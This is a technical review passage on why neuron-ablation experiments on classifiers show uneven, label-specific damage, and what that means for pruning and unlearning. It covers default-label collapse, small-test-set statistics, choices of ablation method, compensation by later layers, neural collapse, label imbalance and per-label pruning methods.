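A badly damaged classifier often gives nearly every input the same label, its default label. Let *p* be that label's share of the test set. Its recall is 1, because the network never misses it, and its precision is *p*, so its F1 is

2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Every other label has an F1 of zero, so weighting by share gives

weighted F1 = 2*p*² / (1 + *p*)

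The result is 0.034 for *p* = 0.14 and 0.079 for *p* = 0.22. Both figures appear in Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues' tables, so at least some of their damaged models probably gave every input the same label.

Such a collapse looks like extreme class-wise asymmetry. If the default label is Normal and each of the five labels has ten examples, Normal keeps a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.33, while both scores drop to zero for the other four labels. The same scores would appear whichever label's neurons were silenced, as long as the damage was severe enough, so they do not show that each of the four depends on specialised neurons or that Normal is robust.

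*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect this pattern. On eight datasets, including one of product reviews classified by DistilBERT, networks' predictions changed as inputs became less like the training data. They moved towards the one output that would minimise the training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier, this output is the proportion of each label in the training data. In the networks they examined, unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants that each layer adds determined the output.

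Their experiments changed the inputs rather than silencing neurons, but zeroing neurons also weakens the signal. In the extreme case, where all 768 neurons in the last layer are silenced, the output layer receives the same zeros for every input and must predict the same label every time.

Collapse can also happen between two labels. Khemais works out the conditions in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026). Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the margin of Bashlite over Normal on Bashlite recordings and subtracts 4 on normal ones, while the rest of the network always adds 1. The margins are +5 and −3, so both predictions are correct. Without the neuron, both margins are +1, so the network labels everything Bashlite. Recall falls from 100% to zero for Normal and stays at 100% for Bashlite, although the neuron contributed equally to both. The sign of the remaining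 margin determines which label appears to depend on the neuron.

The exact result requires that the removed contributions be equal and opposite and that no other neuron separate the two labels. Khemais also derived a version that allows some deviation from these conditions. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, only about one in ten input pairs met its conditions, but collapse occurred in about four times as many.

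A complete collapse, where the model predicts one label for every input, can't explain all of the SYNAPSE results. BERT's F1 on label 3 was 0.923. Predicting label 3 for every input would give that score only if label 3 made up 86% of the test set. BERT must have distinguished label 3 inputs from most others, though it could have confused the remaining labels with one another.

### About ten examples per label

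The SYNAPSE test sets appear to have been very small. The emotion test set had 50 texts, since 8 changed predictions make up 16% of it and 29 make up 58%. Every accuracy reported for the malware models is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests that their test set had 50 recordings. That is about eight texts per emotion and ten recordings per malware label. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues say they repeated selected emotion tests on larger batches.

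With ten examples, 8 correct answers give a recall of 80%, with an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. If none of the ten are correct, the true recall could still be as high as 31%. If the classifier gets 8 out of 10 examples right for one label after silencing and 4 out of 10 for another, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time even if the true recalls were equal.

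The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails for a sample this small. For 8 out of 10 it gives an impossible upper limit of 1.05, and for 0 out of 10 it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 test questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 10 is 0.49 to 0.94, slightly narrower than Clopper–Pearson but still wide.

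F1 scores for single labels are just as unstable. BERT's F1 of 0.923 on label 3 is what six correct predictions and one mistake would give (12/13), and a second mistake would reduce it to 0.857. A larger sample could produce the same score, but not a much larger one, because the whole test set is only 50.

The emotion model's weighted F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.882 in the best of the per-label runs. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues suggest that silencing may have removed spurious correlations. However, in a test of 50 texts, this gain amounts to about one extra correct answer, and the best of several runs is likely to beat the baseline by about that much even if silencing does nothing useful.

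The finding that BERT was unchanged with 30% of its neurons silenced has the same limitation. If none of 50 predictions changed, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as 7%.

### An empty ranking and no random controls

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues left DistilBERT out of one experiment because its probe "assigned zero importance to all neurons". A very strong penalty or a failure in training could cause this. If DistilBERT's per-label rankings came from the same probe, they contained no information, because all the neurons would be tied for every label. Their order would depend on how the software breaks ties, and all five labels would probably have the same list.

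In that case, DistilBERT's results would be an accidental control experiment, in which silencing one arbitrary list of neurons left label 2 with an F1 of 0.730 and destroyed performance on label 3. That gap is nearly as wide as BERT's, so gaps of this size could arise without a ranking that finds specialised neurons. However, the silencing experiments may have used another probe, or may have silenced different shares of neurons for different labels, as the paper doesn't give the shares behind these figures.

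The paper has no deliberate control that silences random neurons. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) silenced randomly chosen units in a layer 100 times and averaged the change in accuracy for each label. Class 7 lost the most accuracy and class 3 the least. The study suggests that class 3 may have had more redundant neurons. An uneven response to silencing can therefore be a property of the labels, regardless of which neurons are silenced.

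BERT-type models pose a further risk because a few of their neurons affect almost everything the model does. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified dimensions with unusually large weights in the same position across layers. Disabling these weights, less than 0.0001% of the model, lowered performance by up to 44 points. A follow-up, *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), replicated the effect and compared it with removing one or two random dimensions from five fine-tuned copies of the model. If one label's list of neurons included such a dimension and another's didn't, the first label would look far more fragile. A random control of the same size would often leave out the dimension and so fail to expose the problem, but controls matched for activation size would reveal it.

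Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the comparisons that SYNAPSE lacks, though for tasks instead of labels. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, to look for the parts of five language models that matter for each task. They then silenced those parts and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by silencing its own parts, other tasks' parts, and random parts of the same number and type.

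Silencing a task's own whole attention heads and MLP blocks reduced its performance by only 0.7 points more than silencing another task's. For single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. (A second method of choosing parts gave 5.4 and 26.8.) This supports a version of the SYNAPSE reading, in which large components are shared and sets of neurons are fairly specific. But the selected neurons varied greatly from example to example. Those selected for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. A label's list of neurons may likewise be an average that describes few of its inputs well.

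### Zero, mean and resampled values

SYNAPSE silences neurons by setting them to zero, which is one of three common ways to ablate a neuron. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The choice can determine which label is harmed. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 2 on Bashlite, 4 on Bdvl and 0 on Normal, and the three labels are equally common. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes the neuron's activation.

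| Replacement | Change on Bashlite | Change on Bdvl | Change on Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean, which is 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Value from a random recording, on average | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |

Normal can't lose any accuracy under zero ablation, and Bashlite can't lose any under mean ablation. The label that appears robust therefore depends on the ablation method, even for the same neuron in the same network.

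Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on a single scale. They pair each input with one that has the opposite answer. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its natural value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. For a Bashlite recording with an activation of 2, paired with a Bdvl recording with an activation of 4, halfway is 3. Replacing the activation with the mean of 2 is a dose of +1 for Bashlite, which changes nothing, and −1 for Bdvl, which is a complete swap. Replacing it with zero is also a different intervention for each label. It is a dose of +3 for Bashlite, which exaggerates the evidence for that label, and −3 for Bdvl, which pushes the activation well past a typical Bashlite value.

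Zero ablation has another drawback in transformers. All the components read from and write to a shared set of running totals, called the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can give later ones inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero and mean ablation and found that more components had to be kept under zero ablation to preserve performance. Mean ablation keeps whatever the component adds on every input and is less disruptive.

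Resampling uses a value that occurs in practice, but that value may be evidence for the wrong label. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the effect of such misleading values spoofing. Its method replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage, so the remaining loss more closely reflects the missing information. The usual methods typically did far more damage than this minimum, both for single components and for circuits.

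None of these methods guarantees a natural internal state, because the combination of neuron values may never occur naturally even if each value is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured departures from natural states under three popular kinds of intervention and found them in all three. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. In a real network, the correct mechanism isn't known in advance, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. The simplest protection available is to repeat the experiments with another kind of ablation. Li and Subramani did this with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

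### Compensation by later layers

Silencing a neuron can also understate its contribution, because later layers compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled an attention layer in a language model, another attention layer increased its effect. In the middle layers, this increase and a change in later MLP layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the repair by subtraction. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The loss can also be larger than the direct effect, when later components work less well on the altered input.

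A well-studied example is the part of GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are responsible for much of the model's preference for "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. In the intact model, a completely inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant component, so no score computed there for single components can find it. Gong and colleagues instead measure how much the effect of silencing each head grows once the three main heads are removed.

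Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes mainly from counterweights, components that already push against the key neurons in the intact model, rather than from a backup switching on. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of an intervention on one or two key neurons and measured the contributions of later neurons and directions. Of the 81 they measured, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the intervention's strength, and 52 of those were counterweights. When the key signal weakens, the counterweights oppose it less, so the final answer changes less than expected.

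Silencing a neuron can also look harmless without any such adjustment. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the margin of Bashlite over Normal on Bashlite recordings and nothing on normal ones, and the rest of the network subtracts 3. The margin on a Bashlite recording is 5. Silencing either neuron lowers it to 1, but the prediction stays correct. Copying either neuron's Bashlite activation into a normal recording raises that recording's margin from −3 to 1, which changes the prediction. Khemais proves for a general model of this kind that copying measures how much a neuron's contribution differs between two inputs, while silencing measures the size of its contribution on one input.

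BERT's stability with 30% of its neurons silenced has at least three possible explanations. The neurons may have been unimportant, other neurons may have carried the same information, or later layers may have compensated. Transformers can compensate easily because each layer adds new values to the residual stream, and attention can copy information to the classification token from the rest of the input. Much of the signal lost by silencing a neuron after layer 3 may therefore be restored by layer 4. The SYNAPSE ranking uses only activations at the classification token, and Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out attention pathways.

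The ability of other neurons to compensate for silenced ones can differ between labels. If Bashlite has backup neurons and TheTick doesn't, silencing equally important neurons will reduce performance only on TheTick. A large drop in performance is then as much a sign of missing backups as of strong specialisation.

### Checks for a claim of specialisation

The SYNAPSE results fit the idea that transformers share most neurons between labels and specialise unevenly, but a combination of weak labels, default predictions and chance could also explain them. The checks below, listed roughly in the order an experimenter would need them, would help distinguish these explanations.

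1. **Rank on one set of examples and test on another.** Report each label's recall and precision before silencing, with confidence intervals. A label with 80 correct answers out of 100 has an interval of 0.71 to 0.87, which is narrow enough to detect a large drop. Leave out labels that the intact model barely recognises.

2. **Use two unrelated ranking methods.** Probe weights can mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with the network, so a second ranking should come from something else, such as differences in mean activation or single-neuron ablation. Confirm that neither ranking is empty or mostly tied. Li and Subramani's two methods agreed poorly on the neurons for the same task, with an average Jaccard index of 0.16, so it matters whether the silencing results agree even when the lists don't.

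3. **Silence random and matched sets.** Draw at least 100 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer. Then draw sets that also match the label's list in typical activation size, or in the overall damage they do. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the real one in damage, effect on the output and depth. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backup heads. Repeat the main comparison with mean or resampled values.

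4. **Measure the full cross-effect matrix.** Silence each label's list, record the change in recall for every label, and compare the losses along both rows and columns. If a list does no damage, silence it together with likely backups before calling it unimportant.

5. **Shuffle the labels.** Assign the training labels at random, repeat the whole ranking procedure, and silence the resulting lists. With 19 shuffles, the real list has to do more selective damage than all of them to reach the usual 5% significance level. This test includes the ranking step, so it also catches asymmetry that the probe or the tie-breaking rule creates.

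6. **Repeat with several seeds.** Retrain the probe on different samples of the data to test the ranking, and fine-tune the classifier again from different random seeds to test the network. Compare how concentrated each label is in each copy. If label 2 is fragile in one copy and robust in the next, the result describes that copy and not the label.

7. **Count the predictions.** After every ablation, record how often the network predicts each label. If one label takes nearly all the predictions and its F1 is close to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), the network has collapsed onto a default label, and the zeros for the other labels are not evidence of specialisation. Reduce the number of silenced neurons until the predictions spread out again, and compare the labels there.

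## Why some labels depend on fewer neurons than others

A label could depend on more or fewer neurons than others because of how many training examples it has, how varied those examples are, how closely it resembles another label, or how easy it is to separate from the rest. A phenomenon called neural collapse provides a symmetric baseline.

### The symmetric baseline

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, with the same number of examples for every label, and continued training after the networks classified their training images correctly. Late in training, all the images with a given label produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. With the overall mean subtracted, the labels' mean activation vectors approached equal lengths, with equal angles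 between every pair, and each label's output weights lined up with its mean vector.

With C labels, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1). This corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees for three labels, as in the earlier superposition example with three arrows, and about 96 degrees for ten. These label directions have no class-wise asymmetry, because every label has the same relation to every other.

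Neural collapse doesn't determine how the labels' means line up with individual neurons. As with the three arrows, rotating all the means together can change which label depends on a single neuron.

ReLU networks have less freedom to rotate their activations, which can't be negative. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proved for a simplified ReLU model that the mean activations for different labels are at right angles before the overall mean is subtracted. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) reached the same result for two-layer networks trained on actual inputs. Two lists of non-negative numbers are at right angles only if no position is positive in both, so each neuron would be active for at most one label.

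Even then, labels could depend on different numbers of neurons. In this invented layer of seven neurons, each label's output weights equal its mean activations minus the overall mean. The lead is the correct label's logit minus any other label's logit.

| Label | Activations on its images | Length of mean | Lead | Lead with one of its neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 on one neuron | 2 | 4 | 0 |
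| Truck | 1.41 on each of two neurons | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog | 1 on each of four neurons | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The three class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, so neural collapse is complete. But silencing one neuron stops the network from recognising cats, while reducing its margin for dogs by only a quarter.

Trained networks also use neurons unevenly. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks on balanced data and looked for neurons in the last hidden layer that never activated on any training image of a given label. On three datasets with ten labels each, 51% to 79% of the 4,096 neurons were inactive for some labels and active for others. On average, 24% to 29% of neurons were inactive for a label, far fewer than the 90% or more that exact right angles would require, and the number differed between labels. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto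 didn't silence any neurons, so they measured which neurons respond to a label without testing whether the network needs them to recognise it.

Papyan and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer, so earlier layers could still be asymmetric. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse occurs on training images but not on test images, and researchers normally measure the effects of ablation on test images.

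Differences within a label can also remain after the collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged CIFAR-10's ten labels into five, one of which covered both airplanes and dogs. The activations of a ResNet-18 formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original labels. They split each large cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear probe on the resulting clusters. The probe identified the ten original labels in test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten. The smaller clusters were still present after 1,000 epochs. Label means can therefore be arranged symmetrically even when one label's examples produce two distinct patterns of activation.

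### Label frequency

The symmetry breaks down when some labels have far more training examples than others. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a model that keeps only the last layer. Training can set each example's activations freely, within one limit on the total size of the activations and another on the total size of the output weights. Frequent labels account for most of the loss, so training reduces the loss most by spreading their weights far apart. The weights for rare labels move closer together, and beyond a certain imbalance they become identical.

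Fang and colleagues use the term "minority collapse" for what happens when a network's output weights become the same for all the rare labels. The network then gives those labels equal probability on every input. In a sensitivity matrix based on output weights, the rare labels would have identical columns, so no neuron would distinguish one rare label from another, though each label could still depend on many neurons.

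They tested the prediction by removing training images from some labels in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs. In a ResNet18 trained on seven frequent and three rare labels, the rare labels' weights merged when each frequent label had 5,000 times as many images as each rare label on CIFAR-10, and 3,000 times as many on Fashion-MNIST. At those ratios, each rare label had one or two images.

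Stronger penalties on weights and activations cause minority collapse at much milder imbalances. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived a threshold for a similar model. Suppose there are k₁ frequent labels with n₁ examples each and k₂ rare labels with n₂ examples each. The rare labels merge when

n₁/n₂ ≥ (1/k₁) × (1/(λ√n₂) − k₂)

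where λ is the square root of the product of the two penalty strengths. With five labels of each kind, 100 examples per rare label and λ = 0.005, the threshold is (20 − 5)/5 = 3. ResNet18 behaved as predicted, merging its rare labels when the frequent ones had about 300 images each. The penalty on its output weights was 100 times as strong as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, so no single ratio marks the onset of collapse.

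A network can become less accurate on rare labels even when the data for those labels stay the same. Fang and colleagues kept six Fashion-MNIST images for each rare label and increased the number for each frequent label from six to 6,000. Accuracy on the rare labels fell, to as low as 5.5% in one network. Repeating the rare images during training raised accuracy on the rare labels, from 20% to 57% in a VGG11 network with five such labels.

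These experiments measured weights and accuracy rather than how many neurons each label needs. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, did analyse individual neurons, but in a simplified transformer that learns from pairs of similar inputs instead of labels. They proved that neurons learn rarer features more weakly. They also proved that the number of neurons specialised in any one feature is at least a constant times

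m × d^(−r²)

where m is the number of neurons, d is the number of features and r is how many times more frequent the commonest feature is than the rarest. This minimum falls steeply as the imbalance grows. But it is the same for common and rare features, so it doesn't prove that rare features get fewer specialised neurons than common ones.

The effect of label frequency also depends on how distinct the labels are. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that imbalance did no harm when the labels formed well-separated clusters, and did more harm on more complex datasets.

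### Variety within a label

If one reliable cue identifies a label, a few neurons may be enough to recognise it. A label that covers several kinds of input may need different neurons for each kind. Probes needed only a few neurons to identify months and the word "to", which fits this idea.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) measured how widely small networks spread the recognition of each handwritten digit across their neurons. They silenced many combinations of neurons and averaged how much restoring each neuron improved accuracy on each digit. This average, the Shapley value, can reveal backup neurons that appear unimportant when silenced alone.

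Let cᵢ be neuron i's Shapley value for a digit, and let pᵢ be cᵢ² divided by the sum of the squares for all N neurons. The spread for that digit is

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

D is 0 if one neuron makes the whole contribution and 1 if all neurons contribute equally. In a layer of 100 neurons, D is 0.5 if ten neurons contribute equally and the other 90 contribute nothing.

D was lowest for the digit 1 and highest for 9. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to shape, since a 1 is a straight line and a 9 has complex curves. But the difference could also come from how much the images of each digit vary, or from a 9 looking more like other digits than a 1 does, and this comparison can't separate the three explanations.

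Yang and colleagues directly increased the variety of inputs within a label by merging labels. Their experiment showed that a network can keep two kinds of input distinct within one label, but not whether that label then needs more neurons.

### Similarity between labels

Two similar labels may share most of their neurons but depend heavily on the few that distinguish them. Suppose eight neurons each add 1 to the logits for both 4 and 9. A ninth neuron detects a closed loop and adds 2 to the logit for 9, while the output layer always adds 1 to the logit for 4. On an image of a 9, the logits are 10 for 9 and 9 for 4. Silencing a shared neuron lowers both by 1, so the network still predicts 9. Silencing the loop detector lowers only the logit for 9, to 8, and the network predicts 4.

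Dixit and colleagues found some evidence that similar labels share neurons. In a network with 50 hidden neurons, the neurons' contributions were most strongly correlated for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* found that in larger convolutional networks, similar labels did not necessarily have similar patterns of activation, selectivity or ablation damage. Neither study made labels more or less alike to see whether their neurons changed, or tested whether only a few neurons distinguish similar labels.

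### Ease of separation

Some labels are difficult for more than one kind of network. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) compared two architectures on CIFAR-100, a balanced dataset with 100 labels. For both architectures, the five hardest labels included otter and girl, and the five easiest included motorcycle, road and sunflower. Two sets of five labels chosen at random would share 0.25 labels on average.

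*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* tested whether such differences are related to the number of neurons. In its Fashion-MNIST network, more than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for pullovers. Almost three times as many units had their most selective ablation effect on trousers as on pullovers.

The researchers measured how separable each label was by placing the test images on a two-dimensional map and counting how many of each image's six nearest neighbours shared its label. The table shows how strongly this score correlated with the number of units tied to each label in networks trained on three datasets.

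| Dataset | Units most selective for the label | Units whose ablation affects the label most selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.61 (p = 0.06) | 0.68 (p = 0.03) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.28 (p = 0.44) | −0.31 (p = 0.38) |
| Japanese characters | 0.30 (p = 0.40) | 0.50 (p = 0.14) |

Only the correlation of 0.68 is statistically significant. It is based on ten labels, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.92. If there were no real relationship, at least one of six independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or less about 17% of the time.

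The clothing and digit studies measured different things, which may explain why their results also seem to conflict. The clothing study counted the units that affect a label more than they affect others, and found many for trousers, which were easy to separate. The digit study measured how evenly all neurons, including shared ones, contribute to a label, and found that the digit 1, a simple shape, relies on the fewest. An easily separated label might have many distinctive features, each with its own units, or a single feature that is sufficient.

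Labels with higher initial error may also be more fragile. When the researchers silenced a random half of the units in a layer, these labels tended to lose more accuracy. The correlations were 0.60 for Japanese characters, 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits, but none was significant. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that hard labels depend on fewer neurons, because they may lose more accuracy just from having more examples close to the boundary with another label.

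*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) varied task difficulty directly by training networks to sort images with four labels into two groups, using either an easy or a hard grouping of the same images. The hard grouping left fewer live units (units that can still activate) in all 15 pairs of networks, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers added a constant to the encoder's biases. In a separate test with a different output layer, more labels left more live units, with the median rising from 10 for two labels to 50 for 32 labels. The study concludes that the number of live units isn't a consistent measure of a task's complexity. It counted live units for the whole network, not for each label.

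### Interventions and correlations

Label frequency is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, because researchers have changed it directly and seen the effects on particular labels. Training methods also matter. When Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 most important of 200 neurons from their digit networks, accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties, but only to 50% in networks trained without them. Dropout and batch normalisation changed how much labels depended on single neurons in AlexNet. The self-supervised audio model had neurons for labels that had none in the supervised model.

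| Possible cause | What researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequency | Number of training examples | Output weights and accuracy on rare labels |
| Variety within a label | Merged pairs of labels | Clusters of activations |
| Similarity between labels | Nothing | Correlations between labels' neuron contributions |
| Ease of separation | Grouping of four labels | Live units in the whole network |
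| Training method | Penalties, dropout, batch normalisation | Accuracy after ablation |

None of these experiments changed a property of one label and then measured how many neurons that label depended on. Researchers could do this by merging labels. They could train some networks with a label for airplanes and others with a single label for airplanes and dogs, using the same number of images for each label, then silence neurons cumulatively and compare how many each label depends on. To test the effect of similarity between labels, they could train digit classifiers with and without the digit 4 and compare how much 9 depends on a few neurons, to see whether removing 4 reduces that dependence. Both experiments would require many trained copies of each network.

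## Pruning, unlearning and splitting a classifier by label

Engineers change trained classifiers label by label for three main purposes. Pruning makes the network smaller and should preserve its accuracy on every label. Unlearning removes one label and should preserve accuracy on the others. Splitting divides the network into modules, one per label, for reuse in other classifiers.

### Pruning and the labels it harms

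Magnitude pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels. For each label, they tested whether pruning changed its accuracy relative to the network's overall accuracy.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Labels significantly affected, of 1,000 |
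|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights, none removed | 76.5% | 119 |

About 50 labels would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the 68 that passed at the lightest compression level are weak evidence of harm. The 372 that passed at 70% are stronger evidence. Some of these labels gained relative to the average, but the losses were much larger than the gains, so most of the harm from compression fell on a few labels.

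Hooker and colleagues also looked at images whose most common prediction changed after pruning. With 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar labels, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning can therefore reduce accuracy on a label without removing any neuron specialised for it, by changing predictions for images that were close to a decision boundary.

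Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much a group of examples can lose:

R(a) ≤ ‖g(a)‖ × Δ + ½ × λ(a) × Δ² + higher-order terms

R(a) is the rise in the group's average loss, and Δ is the distance between the network's weights before and after pruning. The gradient g(a) describes how the group's loss changes as the weights start to move, and λ(a), the largest curvature of that loss, describes how quickly the gradient changes.

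Small groups tend to have large gradients because training stops where the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, cancel out. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the smaller group's gradient must be nine times as large. Curvature tends to be high for groups with many examples near the decision boundary. Suppose Δ is 0.5, the common group has a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, and the rare group has a gradient of 0.9 and a curvature of 4. Without the higher-order terms, the limits are 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 for the common group and 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 for the rare one.

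In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 that predicted ethnicity from photographs of faces, so the groups were also the labels. As pruning increased, accuracy on the largest label, with 42% of the images, stayed level or rose, while accuracy on the smallest, with 7%, fell drastically. The formula gives only an upper limit on the harm, so a label with a high limit could still be unharmed. It also depends on how far the weights move, not on which ones are removed, so it explains unequal damage without assuming that any neuron is specialised. Tran and colleagues reduced most of the disparity by adding a training penalty for differences between groups in gradient size and distance to the decision boundary.

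*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that most of the per-label damage from pruning small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices was avoidable. It came from applying the pruning recipe layer by layer, including to the input layer, though a smaller part of the damage remained. The paper does not dispute the results for large image classifiers, where standard software leaves the first layer unpruned.

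### Scoring weights and filters by label

*An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) scores each neuron separately for each label before deciding what to prune. The score is Taylor importance, which uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if the neuron were removed. The paper gives the example of a neuron that detects whiskers, which may matter a great deal for cats and hardly at all for anything else.

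The per-label scores still have to be combined into one decision per neuron, and averaging them brings back the weakness of a global ranking. Taking each neuron's maximum score over the labels would protect the whisker neuron, but the study found this "too sensitive". A high score for a single label could make a neuron seem more important than it was, and overall accuracy fell.

*An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes a feedback loop in pruning by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers to find which filters contributed to it. Once pruning has lowered a label's accuracy, the filters that support that label receive lower relevance scores, so the next round is more likely to remove them. To counter this, the method checks the harmonic mean of the per-label accuracies after each step. For accuracies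 of 100%, 100% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 70% but the harmonic mean is 25%. If the harmonic mean falls, the method prunes fewer filters at a time. If removing even one filter lowers it, the method searches for the filter whose removal leaves the harmonic mean highest. At high pruning rates, some imbalance between the labels' accuracies may still be unavoidable.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that a label's losses come from its own part of the network. Zhang divided DeiT-III, a vision transformer, into 74,160 nodes, mostly single neurons. For each of 100 ImageNet labels, an optimiser searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about that label while every other node stayed at its average activation. The circuits contained 15% of the nodes on average.

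Zhang then removed 70% of the weights without retraining and, for one label at a time, put some of them back. The table shows how much of the drop in the labels' log-probabilities restoring them reversed. The pruning method Wanda ranks each weight by its size times the size of its typical input.

| Weights put back | After Wanda pruning | After magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| In the label's own circuit | 93% | 81% |
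| With the highest label-specific importance scores | 65% | 66% |
| In other labels' circuits, among random nodes, or matched for pruning score | At most 42% | At most 42% |

Pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the label's own circuit brought it back to 92%. Restoring weights could also have raised accuracy by making the network predict "alligator" too often. Some of the gradient-based scores caused that problem, but the circuits did not. Each repair covered only one label, in its own copy of the network, so the experiment doesn't show that a single pruned network could protect all 1,000 labels.

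Labels with larger circuits also lost more accuracy in networks pruned to 90% and then retrained, with correlations of about 0.4. The relationship remained after Zhang accounted for gradient size, distance to the boundary and four other known factors. Pruning removes weights throughout the network, so it does more damage to labels that need many nodes. In single-neuron ablation, by contrast, a label that depends on only one neuron is the most vulnerable.

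### Removing a label's channels

Unlearning a label requires finding parts of the network that matter for that label and can be removed with little effect on the others. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, looked for such channels with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document. They designed the method for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network without sending their data to the server. Each device sends only its channels' average activations for each label.

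In their version, channels take the place of words and labels take the place of documents:

TF = channel's mean activation on the label / sum of all channels' mean activations on the label

IDF = log[(1 + number of labels) / (1 + number of labels on which the channel is at least as active as the average channel)]

The score is TF × IDF. Here it is for three invented channels and three labels, using natural logarithms.

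| Channel | Mean on cats | Mean on dogs | Mean on trucks | IDF | Score for cat | Score for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

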